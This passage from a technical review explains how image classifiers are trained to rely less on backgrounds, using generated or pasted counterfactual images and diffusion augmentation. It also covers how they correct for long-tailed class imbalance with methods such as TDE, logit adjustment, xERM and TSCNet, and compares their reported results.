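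The network approximates the integrals by sampling. It uses a pretrained ResNet-18 to encode the input and 16 context images into feature vectors, then adds each context vector to the input's. A small classifier processes the sums. It is partly Bayesian, which means it learns a distribution over some of its weights and draws 16 samples from it. The prediction is the average of the classifier's outputs.

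Training also mixes the labels. The target is 0.4 times the image's own label plus 0.6 times the average label of the context images. With ten equally common classes, the correct class gets about 0.46 and each of the others about 0.06. This is close to label smoothing, a standard technique that moves a little of the target weight from the correct class to the others, but the amount moved here is large.

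Gendron and colleagues tested the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and made shifted versions by moving the images horizontally or vertically by increasing amounts.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Unshifted | Level 0.1 | Level 0.2 | Level 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.9% | 59.9% | 47.1% | 28.4% |
| Mao and colleagues' method, adapted | 68.2% | 50.7% | 39.7% | 24.4% |
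| Gendron and colleagues, no label mixing | 76.1% | 62.5% | 49.4% | 29.7% |
| Gendron and colleagues, complete | 76.3% | 64.6% | 51.0% | 30.1% |

The network did better than plain ResNet-18 throughout, by 1.7 to 4.7 points. Label mixing contributed up to two of those points. The number of weight samples made almost no difference to accuracy, while using four context images instead of one helped significantly. The Bayesian part therefore seems to matter less than the context images. The network also did better on OfficeHome, which has photographs, product pictures, art and clip art of the same kinds of objects, but it gained little or nothing when trained on the art.

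These tests provide little evidence about backgrounds, because moving a photograph leaves the object in its usual surroundings, and changing from photographs to clip art alters the object as well as the background. The low scores of Mao and colleagues' method are also weak evidence against the original version. Gendron and colleagues replaced its small patch classifier with a modified ResNet-18 to make the comparison of network sizes fair, but selective prediction relies on that classifier having limited capacity.

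### Generating mismatched images

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, make the missing images outright. Their generator has separate networks for an object's shape, its texture and the background. The shape network outputs a mask m, with values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere. The texture network outputs a picture f filled with the object's surface, and the background network a scene b without the object. A fixed formula combines them pixel by pixel:

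image = m · f + (1 − m) · b

For ImageNet, all three networks start as copies of BigGAN, a generator that produces a picture from random noise and a class label. During training, they receive the same noise and label, and their combined image has to resemble the one that the original BigGAN makes from that input. This alone would not separate the parts, because a mask of all ones would let the texture network draw the whole picture. Each network therefore has its own loss:

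- The mask has to be close to 0 or 1 at every pixel, and must not cover everything or nothing.
- The texture picture has to resemble a grid of patches taken from where the object probably is.
- The background must contain nothing that a pretrained detector of conspicuous objects would mark, so the object gradually shrinks and disappears.

After training, each network can receive a different label. One resulting image has the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and a diving scene in the background. With 1,000 classes, a billion label combinations are possible.

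Sauer and Geiger train the ImageNet classifier on equal numbers of real and generated images. The classifier has a shared backbone and several heads, each of which predicts the label given to one of the three networks. For the example above, the shape head should predict "ostrich". Texture and background don't help it do so, because they vary independently of shape in the generated images. The final prediction averages the heads' log-probabilities.

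The effect is clearest in three sets of handwritten digits. In the training images, the colour or texture of the digit matches the label at least 90% of the time, as does that of the background in two of the sets. In the test images, only the digit's shape matches the label.

| Test accuracy | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
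| Original + ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, five environments | not tested | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Original + mismatched images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The second row is a control in which the generated images keep the usual combinations. These images hardly help, so the improvement comes from the mismatched combinations and not from having more images.

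The results on photographs are more modest. Sauer and Geiger used variants of ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. In these variants, each object appears on a background from its own class or from a random one.

| Trained on | Original images | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 points |
| ImageNet + mismatched images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 points |
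| Random-background images only | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 points |

The gap between accuracy on same-class and random backgrounds, a common measure of reliance on context, fell by 4 points. Only 1.2 points came from better accuracy on random backgrounds, and the other 2.8 came from worse accuracy on same-class ones. The last row is a more extreme example, with almost no gap but poor accuracy everywhere. On the full ImageNet test, the mismatched images reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 74.0%.

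The method assumes that an image divides neatly into one object and its background, and that the designer knows which factor defines the label. Sauer and Geiger note that this division doesn't work for scenes with several objects or for medical images. The designer can also choose the wrong factor. A lemon and a lime differ more in colour than in shape, so a classifier that used only shape would confuse them. Keeping a texture head reduces this risk, but it also allows misleading textures to affect the prediction again.

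### Pasting real objects onto other backgrounds

Segmentation models can now supply the masks, so researchers no longer have to generate the objects. If they paste each cut-out object onto a randomly chosen background, the background stops predicting the label, just as random assignment in a clinical trial stops the size of a kidney stone from predicting the treatment. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the new images then learns to rely more on the object, and it needs no averaging at test time.

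Pasting the animals onto random backgrounds would put half of each species in the collection of cows and camels on grass. A cow-shaped animal would then be a cow with probability 0.8 on either background, and a network could learn this probability directly, instead of the 0.58 that the back-door average gave. Pasting also works if every cow in the collection stands on grass, since it creates the missing images of cows on sand. But it assumes that the mask contains the whole object and that the label applies to the object alone.

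Roder and Schweighofer tested that case on Waterbirds by removing all the training images with a bird on the wrong background. Their method, AutoBackSwap, cuts out each bird, fills the hole and pastes other birds onto the background. They compared it with heavy augmentation, which blends training images (Mixup), splices them (CutMix) and varies their colours. The figures are for the worst combination of bird and background.

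| Training method | With some birds on the wrong background | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| GroupDRO (the same method as GDRO) | 82.2% | 27.6% |

AutoBackSwap reached 92.2% without any such birds, 13.1 points above the next best method, which also uses masks. Methods that reweight or realign existing images failed in this setting because they had no exceptions to use. Filling the holes realistically made little difference, and even filling them with the image's average colour lowered the score by only about 2 points. Masks that cut off part of the bird did much more harm than masks that included some background.

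Waterbirds is a favourable test because its makers also built it by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Spawrious, a dataset of images of dogs in different landscapes, comes from an image generator. Across its six tasks, the gains in worst-group accuracy ranged from zero on the easiest to 38 points, and heavy augmentation again did worse than ordinary training.

Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, applied the idea to all of ImageNet, varying the position and size of the objects as well. Their experiments on TinyImageNet, a subset with 200 classes, separate these effects for a small vision transformer:

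| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 68.3% |
| Objects moved and resized on their own backgrounds | 69.9% |
| Objects on backgrounds from the same class | 75.5% |
| Objects on backgrounds from any class | 77.5% |

Most of the improvement came from changing the background, and implausible combinations worked best. The test images were ordinary, so the method did not reduce accuracy on familiar images, whereas the generated mismatches of 2021 did. Training still had to include real images. On ImageNet, a network trained only on composites reached 68.7% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training, while a schedule that gradually increased the share of real images reached 81.2%.

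The gain from ForAug also depends on the other augmentation used in training. With moderate augmentation, ForAug raised a medium-sized transformer's accuracy from 77.6% to 81.1% on ImageNet and by 16 points on ImageNet-A. With stronger augmentation, a transformer of the same size stayed at 81.9% on ImageNet and gained 2.0 points instead of 10.3 on ImageNet-Rendition. Plain augmentation can thus provide much of the same benefit on ImageNet, although it hurt performance on Waterbirds and Spawrious.

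Composites also have a weakness as test images, since a classifier may fail on one because of its cut edges. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) checks for this by blending each object back onto its own surroundings. Any accuracy lost on these images comes from the blending, because the background is unchanged.

If a good mask is available at test time, one can also crop the image to the object. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) reports that, on a corrected version of Waterbirds, a classifier given only the cropped object has a worst-group accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 88.5% for one given the full image. Unlike pasting, which needs masks only during training, cropping needs a mask for every new photograph.

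### Backgrounds from diffusion models

Diffusion models are image generators that learn to remove noise step by step. They can edit a photograph if noise is added to it and the model then removes that noise, guided by a text prompt. Adding more noise allows larger changes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, describe several methods for making training images this way. One of them, Diff-Mix, starts from a photograph of one class and prompts for another, so that the new object appears on the old background. They also warn that earlier papers used such different datasets, generators and classifiers that their results are hard to compare.

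The reported gains under background shift are small. *SGD-Mix* (2025) trained networks on photographs of birds and on synthetic images, then tested them on Waterbirds. Average accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background was 72.49%, compared with 72.47% for Diff-Mix and 70.19% for a baseline that apparently used no synthetic images. In another set-up, *Improving Diffusion-Based Augmentation for Data-Scarce Image Classification* (2026) reports that average accuracy rose from 46.09% to 47.30% and worst-group accuracy from 41.46% to 41.90%.

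*Data Augmentation for Image Classification using Generative AI* (Rahat, Hossain and Ahmed, 2024) presents AGA, a method that keeps the real object and generates only the background, from prompts that a language model helps to write. Rahat and colleagues report that AGA improves accuracy over baseline models by 15.6% on familiar data and 23.5% under distribution shift. Nauen and colleagues found much smaller differences when they compared AGA with CutMix and with their own method, using ten ImageNet classes and the same training recipe for all three.

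| Network | CutMix | AGA (generated backgrounds) | ForAug (real backgrounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.5% | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.2% | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| ViT-Ti | 73.6% | 75.3% | 76.4% |
| ViT-S | 78.9% | 80.5% | 80.9% |

Generated backgrounds raised the two transformers' accuracy by under 2 points and made little difference to the ResNets. Real backgrounds did slightly better in every case, and preparing them took 2.5 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 100 for the generated ones. The comparison comes from ForAug's developers. It measures accuracy on ordinary images, so it doesn't show which method works better on unfamiliar backgrounds.

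Nauen and colleagues give a reason to expect real backgrounds to work better than generated ones. Shuffling real backgrounds breaks the link between object and background but preserves P(s), the frequency of each background, which the back-door formula uses as its weights. A generator replaces P(s) with its own distribution, which may include few of the backgrounds that the classifier will encounter. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with ForAug, found this kind of narrowing in images from fourteen text-to-image generators. Better-looking images did not make better training data, because they had lost fine detail and variety.

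Editing a whole photograph also assumes that the prompt changes only what it mentions. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) points out that a prompt contains no causal structure, so the model relies on correlations in its own training data, and even a small edit can cause spurious changes. If most of the beach photographs in that data show thin cattle, a prompt to move a cow to the beach may also make the cow thinner. The new training images would then contain another correlation between background and animal, the kind they were supposed to remove.

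## Long-tailed classification

In the examples so far, the network made errors because it relied on the background. In long-tailed data, it also relies on class frequencies, so it labels many images from the small tail classes as head classes.

The obvious remedies are to show the network tail images more often or to give errors on them more weight. Ren, Yu and colleagues write in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2020) that showing tail images more often tends to make the network memorise the few there are, and that weighting their errors more heavily can make training unstable. By 2020, two-stage training worked better. It trains the backbone on the unbalanced data, then freezes it and rebalances only the final classifier. *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad* (Tang, Huang and Zhang, 2020) offered a causal explanation for this success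 and a method that needs no second stage.

### Momentum as a confounder

Their explanation starts with the optimiser. Most image classifiers learn by gradient descent with momentum, which remembers earlier steps:

vₜ = μ vₜ₋₁ + gₜ
θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (learning rate) × vₜ

Here θ stands for the network's weights, gₜ is the gradient for the current batch, and μ is usually 0.9. If the gradient stayed constant, v would grow to ten times the gradient's size, and nine-tenths of each step would come from earlier batches.

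Tang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a two-weight network. Images of class A give a gradient of (1, 1) and images of class B give (−1, 1). With 50 images of each, the average is (0, 1), which favours neither class. With 99 images of A and one of B, the average is (0.98, 1), close to A's own gradient. Momentum then keeps pushing the backbone towards features that suit A.

The causal graph has four variables: the momentum M, the feature vector X, the class scores Y, and D, the part of X that points in a "head direction". M affects X because the backbone that produces X was trained with momentum, and it also affects D. M therefore confounds X and Y through the path X ← M → D → Y. D is also a mediator, on the path X → D → Y.

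They regard the confounding as harmful because it makes tail images look like head images to the classifier. The mediator is partly useful. For example, if a photograph of a remote control shares features with televisions and sofas, which are head classes, the object probably belongs in a living room and is unlikely to be a car.

To find the head direction, the method keeps a running average of the feature vectors during training and scales the final average to length 1:

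x̄ₜ = μ x̄ₜ₋₁ + xₜ
d̂ = x̄ / ‖x̄‖

Images from head classes dominate this average because they make up most of the batches, so there is no need to count the images in each class. In a balanced collection of faces, by contrast, the average would be a generic face that doesn't resemble any one person more than the others.

### A normalised classifier and a subtraction

Back-door adjustment for M would require a sum over every possible history of the optimiser. Each training image occurs with only one such history, so Tang and colleagues approximate the sum by dividing the features and the classifier's weights into K groups and treating each group as a separate sample. The training score for class i is:

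(τ/K) Σₖ wᵢᵏ·xᵏ / ((‖wᵢᵏ‖ + γ) ‖xᵏ‖)

They set K to 2, the scale τ to 16 and γ to 1/32. With K = 1 and γ = 0, this would be a cosine classifier, an existing design that scores each class by the angle between its weight vector and the feature vector. Head classes tend to end up with longer weight vectors, which would raise their scores without the division by length.

The derivation is loose because the two halves of a feature vector come from the same network and optimiser history, but it treats them as samples of two different histories. The formula also omits momentum, although the optimiser still uses μ = 0.9. In practice, "causal training" here means training with a normalised classifier.

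The second part of the method applies after training. It computes a total direct effect (TDE), which Tang and colleagues compare to separating a drug's effect from the placebo effect. A patient who takes a dummy pill gets only the placebo effect, so subtracting that patient's improvement leaves the effect of the drug itself. For an image, the "dummy pill" is an empty input that keeps the real image's value of D. Subtracting its score removes what the head direction contributes:

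TDEᵢ = (τ/K) Σₖ [ wᵢᵏ·xᵏ / ((‖wᵢᵏ‖ + γ) ‖xᵏ‖) − α cos(xᵏ, d̂ᵏ) wᵢᵏ·d̂ᵏ / (‖wᵢᵏ‖ + γ) ]

The strength α is adjustable, and α = 1 gives the direct effect as defined.

A two-dimensional example shows what α does. Suppose the head direction and the head class's weight vector are both (1, 0), and the tail class's weight vector is (0, 1). A tail-class image has the feature vector (0.8, 0.6) and a head-class image has (0.96, 0.28), both of length 1. With K = 1, γ = 0 and τ = 1, an image's head score is (1 − α) times the first entry of its feature vector, and its tail score is the second entry.

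| α | Tail image: head score, tail score | Prediction | Head image: head score, tail score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.60 | head (wrong) | 0.96, 0.28 | head (right) |
| 0.5 | 0.40, 0.60 | tail (right) | 0.48, 0.28 | head (right) |
| 1 | 0, 0.60 | tail (right) | 0, 0.28 | tail (wrong) |

Any α between 0.25 and 0.71 classifies both images correctly. The full subtraction fails on the head image because it removes the only evidence for the head class. A real head class also has weights in other directions, so its images can still be classified correctly with a larger α.

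Tang and colleagues chose α by accuracy on validation images, which gave 3.0 for ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed subset of ImageNet. At that value, the subtraction reverses the sign of the head component and doubles its size. The resulting score is no longer the direct effect in the causal graph, and α controls the trade-off between head and tail classes. The team used 1.0 for long-tailed CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for long-tailed CIFAR-100.

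### Results on ImageNet-LT

ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes, each with 5 to 1,280 training images, and a balanced test set. Researchers usually report accuracy separately for classes with more than 100 training images ("frequent" below), 20 to 100 ("medium") and fewer than 20 ("rare"). All the networks in the table use ResNeXt-50, a convolutional backbone.

| Method | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Overall |
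|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.1% | 38.4% | 8.9% | 45.0% |
| Cosine classifier | 67.3% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 47.6% |
| Causal training | 67.9% | 42.7% | 14.7% | 48.6% |
| Best earlier two-stage method | 60.2% | 47.2% | 30.3% | 49.9% |
| Cosine classifier + subtraction | 61.8% | 47.1% | 30.4% | 50.5% |
| Causal training + subtraction | 62.7% | 48.8% | 31.6% | 51.8% |

Causal training improved accuracy in all three groups, but the plain cosine classifier accounts for 2.6 points of the 3.6-point gain. With two groups of features, the cosine classifier reached 48.1%, half a point below causal training.

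The subtraction more than doubled accuracy on rare classes but lowered accuracy on frequent ones by 5.2 points. Overall accuracy rose because all classes have equal weight in the test set and only 385 of the 1,000 are frequent. The 479 medium classes contributed more to the overall gain than the 136 rare ones. The subtraction helped the cosine classifier almost as much, by 2.9 points compared with 3.2.

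An experiment on finding and outlining objects in photographs shows that the method does not distinguish a harmful preference for a frequent class from a useful one. Most candidate regions contain no object of interest, so "background" is by far the most frequent class, and a preference for it is useful. Applying the subtraction to every class reduced average precision from 25.7 to 23.4. When Tang and colleagues exempted the background class by hand, average precision was 28.4.

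### The same correction from Bayes' rule

Correcting for class frequency does not require a causal graph. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, 2020) and Ren and colleagues derived a correction from Bayes' rule, assuming pure label shift, in which P(X|Y) does not change.

1. On the training data, P(y|x) is proportional to P(x|y) P(y).
2. On a balanced test set, every class has the same P(y), so P(y|x) is proportional to P(x|y) alone.
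3. Dividing the training probability by the class's share of the training set therefore gives the right ranking for the balanced test.

Dividing a class's probability by its share of the training images means subtracting the logarithm of that share from its logit. In the two-dimensional example, with Tang and colleagues' scale of 16, the tail image has logits of 12.8 for head and 9.6 for tail. Suppose the head class has 100 times as many training images. Its logit should then fall by ln 100, or 4.6, relative to the tail logit. The head logit becomes 8.2, which is below the tail logit of 9.6, so the image is correctly labelled as tail. For the head image, the head logit falls from 15.4 to 10.8, which is still above the tail logit of 4.5, so its label stays correct.

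One can also build the correction into training. Ren and colleagues use this loss, where n is the number of training images in each class and z the logit:

−log( n_y exp(z_y) / Σᵢ nᵢ exp(zᵢ) )

Including the class counts in the loss accounts for the imbalance during training, so the network's logits suit a balanced test without further correction. Menon and colleagues explain why this works better than giving tail images more weight in an ordinary loss. Once a network fits its training images almost perfectly, the losses are near zero, so reweighting them changes little. The counts inside the logarithm instead require a tail image's score for its own class to exceed its scores for the head classes by a wider margin.

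If cos(x, d̂) is about the same for all images, TDE works much like a frequency-based correction. It subtracts a fixed amount from each class's score, with wᵢ·d̂ in place of the logarithm of the class frequency. Tang and colleagues say in their appendix that TDE and two-stage rebalancing should be theoretically identical in long-tailed classification. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) groups TDE with frequency-based corrections, as methods that shift the logits without correcting the features.

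*Cross-Domain Empirical Risk Minimization for Unbiased Long-tailed Classification* (Zhu, Niu et al., 2021) compares the two approaches on four datasets. These include Places365-LT, which contains photographs of scenes, and iNaturalist 2018, which contains photographs of 8,142 species.

| Method | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | Places365-LT | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.5% | 49.0% | 28.0% | 59.3% |
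| Subtracting log frequency | 45.5% | 48.9% | 36.1% | 66.2% |
| TDE | 44.1% | 51.8% | 37.2% | 63.1% |

Each correction did better than the other on two of the four datasets. Zhu and colleagues' ordinary training reached 49.0% on ImageNet-LT, 4 points more than Tang and colleagues', perhaps because it already used a normalised classifier. Against this baseline, TDE's gain is 2.8 points instead of 6.8.

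The frequency correction is exact only if the network's probabilities match the true ones on the training distribution, a condition that *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the calibration assumption. Neural networks are often overconfident, so Menon and colleagues multiply the logarithm of each class's frequency by an adjustable factor. On CIFAR-10-LT, where the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, accuracy was 77.4% with a factor of 1 and 80.9% with the best factor. TDE reached 80.6% with the same backbone. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) shows that when the correction is part of the training loss, a factor other than 1 removes the guarantee of reaching the lowest balanced error, even with unlimited data.

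### Whether momentum is responsible

Bayes' rule also casts doubt on the claim that momentum causes the bias. On the training distribution, the correct probability of "cow" for the blurred photograph that could show a cow or a yak is 99%, so any optimiser that learns that distribution well will favour cows, with or without momentum. In Tang and colleagues' example with two weights, the tilt from (0, 1) to (0.98, 1) is already present in the average gradient, and momentum only carries it from step to step.

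Tang and colleagues varied μ and found that accuracy on rare classes was the most sensitive to it. This is evidence that momentum affects those classes, but it does not show that removing momentum would eliminate their low accuracy. Menon and colleagues compared momentum with Adam, which also averages past gradients but rescales each weight's steps. With ordinary momentum, the head classes had longer weight vectors. With Adam, vector length was unrelated to class frequency or was even greater for rarer classes, yet the balanced error was about the same. Changing the optimiser therefore changed the lengths of the weight vectors without removing the bias. Because Adam keeps a form of momentum, this comparison does not rule out Tang and colleagues' explanation.

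TDE has one practical advantage in that it needs no class counts. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey, recommends correcting by frequency when the counts are known and warns that such methods tend to fail when they are unknown. Counts may be unavailable when data arrive in a continuous stream, for example, but they are easy to obtain for a fixed set of labelled photographs.

### Doing well on balanced and long-tailed tests

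If the test images are as unbalanced as the training images, favouring rare classes lowers accuracy. Zhu and colleagues removed test images from CIFAR-100 until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest, as in training. On this test set, ordinary training reached 66.4% accuracy and TDE reached 60.8%. On the balanced ImageNet-LT test, TDE found more of the images from rare classes, but when it predicted a rare class it was right 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for ordinary training.

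To test whether TDE learns better features, each backbone was frozen and a new classifier was trained on the full, balanced dataset. Features from ordinary training and from TDE both gave 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and they also performed equally on CIFAR-100 and Places365. TDE's gains therefore came from moving the boundary between head and tail classes.

Their own method, cross-domain empirical risk minimisation (xERM), trains a new network with the help of two others:

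1. Train one network that favours head classes and one that favours tail classes. TDE supplies both, since switching off the subtraction gives the first.
2. For each training image, compute both networks' losses, Lₕ and Lₜ, and the weight w = Lₕ^γ / (Lₕ^γ + Lₜ^γ).
3. Train the new network to match the true label with weight w and the tail-favouring network's prediction with weight 1 − w.

Suppose the first network gives a tail image's correct label a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.5. Their losses are 2.30 and 0.69. With γ = 1.5, the value used for ImageNet-LT, w is 0.86, so the new network learns mostly from the true label. For a head image that the second network gets wrong, w is small and the new network learns mostly from the second network's softer prediction.

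| ImageNet-LT | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Balanced test | Long-tailed test (50 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.6% | 42.9% | 15.0% | 49.0% | 67.7% |
| TDE | 62.7% | 49.0% | 31.4% | 51.8% | 63.0% |
| xERM with TDE | 68.6% | 50.0% | 27.5% | 54.1% | 67.7% |

xERM matched ordinary training on frequent classes and on the long-tailed test while keeping most of TDE's gain on rare classes. Its features were also better, giving 58.9% after retraining the classifier on balanced data. Learning from another network's predictions, known as distillation, often helps by itself. Zhu and colleagues tested this by using the same w for every image, which improved on ordinary training but fell well short of xERM.

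The causal justification treats the choice between a balanced and a long-tailed collection as a confounder S, which affects both the images and the predicted labels. Back-door adjustment averages the predictions for the two collections with equal weight. For the blurred animal, this gives "cow" a probability of about 0.75, halfway between the correct values of 0.99 for the long-tailed collection and 0.50 for the balanced one. No single probability can be optimal for both collections, so the adjustment is a compromise on ambiguous images. The better features explain more convincingly why xERM did well on both tests, because they make fewer images ambiguous.

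### Imbalance within classes

The frequency correction assumes that each class looks the same in training and testing. Kaihua Tang, the first author of the TDE paper, later led a study of cases where this assumption fails, *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2022). Tang and colleagues point out that the images within a class are often long-tailed too. For example, most doves in a collection may be white and a few brown, and most tractors may stand in fields.

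They divide the information in an image into class-specific components C, such as a wheel, and attributes A, such as colour, posture or background. The probability of class k is then a product of three factors:

P(k | C, A) = [P(C|k) / P(C)] × [P(A|k, C) / P(A|C)] × P(k)

Correcting for class frequency does not remove the association between class and background. Suppose that tractors are far more common than harvesters, and that 90% of tractors but only 30% of harvesters appear in fields. After the correction, the classifier no longer favors tractors because they are common, but a field in the photograph still multiplies the odds of "tractor" by three. This helps if the test photographs follow the same pattern and hurts if they show harvesters mostly in fields. A causal approach can help here because class counts contain no information about fields.

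The 2022 study built two benchmarks, ImageNet-GLT and MSCOCO-GLT, to measure class imbalance and attribute imbalance separately and together. ImageNet has no attribute labels, so the study used a pretrained network to cluster the images within each class, then drew equal numbers from each cluster for the test set. One test changes only the class frequencies between training and testing, another keeps the classes balanced throughout and changes only the attributes, and a third changes both.

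Their method, invariant feature learning (IFL), resembles the grouping in CaaM. After some ordinary training, it treats the model's low confidence in an image's correct label as a sign that the image has rare attributes. It creates a second environment in which the 20% of each class with the lowest confidence make up 80% of the class's images, so each appears 16 times as often as each remaining image. A modified loss then pulls the features of each class towards a single centre that must suit both environments. The method updates the environments during training.

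Tang and colleagues report that nearly all existing long-tailed methods failed to handle attribute imbalance, and that IFL improved every type of method they combined it with. IFL with standard augmentation beat most long-tailed methods, so simpler methods can solve part of the problem. *Delving into Semantic Scale Imbalance* (2022) also found that addressing both kinds of imbalance significantly improved accuracy on ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist. IFL shares a limitation with other methods that infer groups from a network's mistakes, because low confidence can also have other causes, such as a wrong label.

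Tail classes make this problem worse. Five photographs of a harvester, even if chosen at random, cover only a few of the possible colours, angles and settings. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) describes a related limit of the frequency correction when large pretrained networks are adapted. The correction assumes that P(X|Y) is unchanged, and because it is based on counts, it cannot fix the wide scatter that remains in the features of new tail images.

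### Causal methods on vision transformers

*Empowering Vision Transformers with Multi-Scale Causal Intervention for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that TDE and xERM help much less on a vision transformer (ViT) than on a ResNet. It proposes a two-stage method, TSCNet, which treats background and class frequency as separate confounders.

The first stage deals with the background. An existing tool locates the main object in each training image, and the method cuts the object out and stores what remains. It then uses these remains in two ways:

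- At the level of patches, it adds the patches of a randomly chosen background to those of the training image, so the transformer has to classify the object with a second, unrelated scene present.
- At the level of features, it clusters the stored backgrounds, takes the average feature vector of each cluster and adds a weighted sum of these averages to the image's own features.

The random choice in the first step is a fair approximation of back-door adjustment because the added background does not depend on the object. The second step departs from the formula because its weights depend on how each cluster interacts with the image's features, whereas back-door adjustment weights each background by its overall frequency.

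The second stage balances the classes by creating extra images with the Fourier transform, which splits an image into amplitudes and phases. The phases hold most of the layout, and the amplitudes hold low-level properties such as contrast. TSCNet keeps an image's phases and mixes its amplitudes with those of another image. It strengthens the mixing for classes that the network already handles well and weakens it for the others.

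The table shows results on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance of 100 to 1. Prompt tuning adapts a pretrained transformer by learning a few extra input vectors. LPT, a non-causal method, learns separate prompts for groups of classes.

| Backbone | Method | Overall | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary training | 40.4% | 66.1% | 12.8% |
| ResNet-50 | TDE | 45.0% | 64.4% | 20.2% |
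| ResNet-50 | xERM | 45.5% | 68.0% | 17.4% |
| ResNet-50 | TSCNet | 47.2% | 64.0% | 25.8% |
| ViT | Ordinary training | 79.5% | 92.9% | 61.3% |
| ViT | TDE | 80.3% | 93.7% | 62.4% |
| ViT | xERM | 79.9% | 93.0% | 61.5% |
| ViT | TSCNet | 86.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| ViT with prompt tuning | Ordinary training | 81.2% | 93.0% | 65.7% |
| ViT with prompt tuning | LPT | 86.1% | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| ViT with prompt tuning | TSCNet | 88.7% | 93.4% | 83.0% |

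Changing the backbone mattered far more than any causal method. Moving from ResNet-50 to the ViT added 39 points, while TDE added 4.6 on the ResNet and 0.8 on the ViT. Yan and colleagues attribute TDE's small gain on the ViT to the ViT's features, which combine information from the whole image, making confusions between similar classes harder to correct. Another possible reason is that the ViT presumably started from pretrained weights, since it reached nearly 80% in 40 rounds of training. Better features leave fewer images ambiguous, and class frequency changes the prediction only for ambiguous images. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations because the architecture and probably the pretraining both differ.

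TSCNet beat LPT by 2.6 points with the same kind of backbone. Its lead was smaller at a milder imbalance of 10 to 1, where it reached 91.5% with prompt tuning and LPT reached 90.8%. On the plain ViT, TSCNet reached 90.5%, slightly below the 90.7% of GPaCo, another non-causal method. On food photographs, where the test set was also imbalanced, TSCNet led LPT by 4.5 points.

Yan and colleagues also added TSCNet's parts one at a time, using the ViT and CIFAR-100-LT at 50 to 1.

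| Parts of TSCNet | Overall | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 93.2% | 71.2% |
| Background patches | 83.9% | 94.4% | 72.8% |
| Background features | 82.8% | 94.2% | 71.3% |
| Both | 84.5% | 94.3% | 74.8% |
| Both + balanced extra images | 86.4% | 93.3% | 80.5% |
| Both + balanced extra images of varying strength | 87.7% | 93.7% | 81.9% |

Handling the background accounted for just under half of the overall gain but only a third of the gain on tail classes. The rest came from the second stage, which combines class balancing with augmentation. Yan and colleagues did not report results for a plain frequency correction on the same first-stage features, so it is unclear how much their more elaborate second stage improves on this.

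They tested whether the stored background features need to contain real backgrounds. Using only the feature-level step, they replaced the cluster averages with other vectors.

| Added features | Overall | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| No feature-level step | 81.7% | 71.2% |
| Random | 82.1% | 70.2% |
| Zeros | 81.6% | 68.8% |
| Averages of whole images | 82.0% | 70.3% |
| Real backgrounds | 82.8% | 71.3% |

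Real backgrounds did best, but beat random vectors by only 0.7 points, or 70 of the 10,000 test images. Random vectors alone gave more than a third of the improvement over the plain ViT. On tail classes, real backgrounds were just 0.1 points better than leaving the step out. Without figures for the variation between training runs, such small differences are weak evidence that the step adjusts for background. The evidence is somewhat stronger on the food photographs, where random vectors reached 80.6% and real backgrounds 82.6%, although the paper's other ablation gives 82.0% for what appears to be the same set-up. Yan and colleagues did not run the random-vector control for the patch-level step, which contributed more.

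### Later results without a causal graph

On ImageNet-LT, non-causal methods overtook TDE and xERM within a few years. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) lists the accuracy of three with the same ResNeXt-50 backbone: RIDE (2021) at 55.7%, BCL (2022) at 57.8% and GLMC (2023) at 56.3%. TDE had reached 51.8% and xERM 54.1%. RIDE combines several networks, which gives it an advantage over single networks. BCL and GLMC mainly change how the network learns its features, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that moving the boundary between head and tail classes does not improve the features.

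Correcting for frequency still helps these stronger methods a little. *Prior2Posterior* observes that a trained network's bias toward each class may differ from the class's share of the training set. It estimates this bias from the network's average predictions and divides the predictions by it. This raised BCL from 57.8% to 58.1% and GLMC from 56.3% to 57.8%. Like TDE, it corrects for a bias measured in the trained network, but it derives the correction from Bayes' rule.

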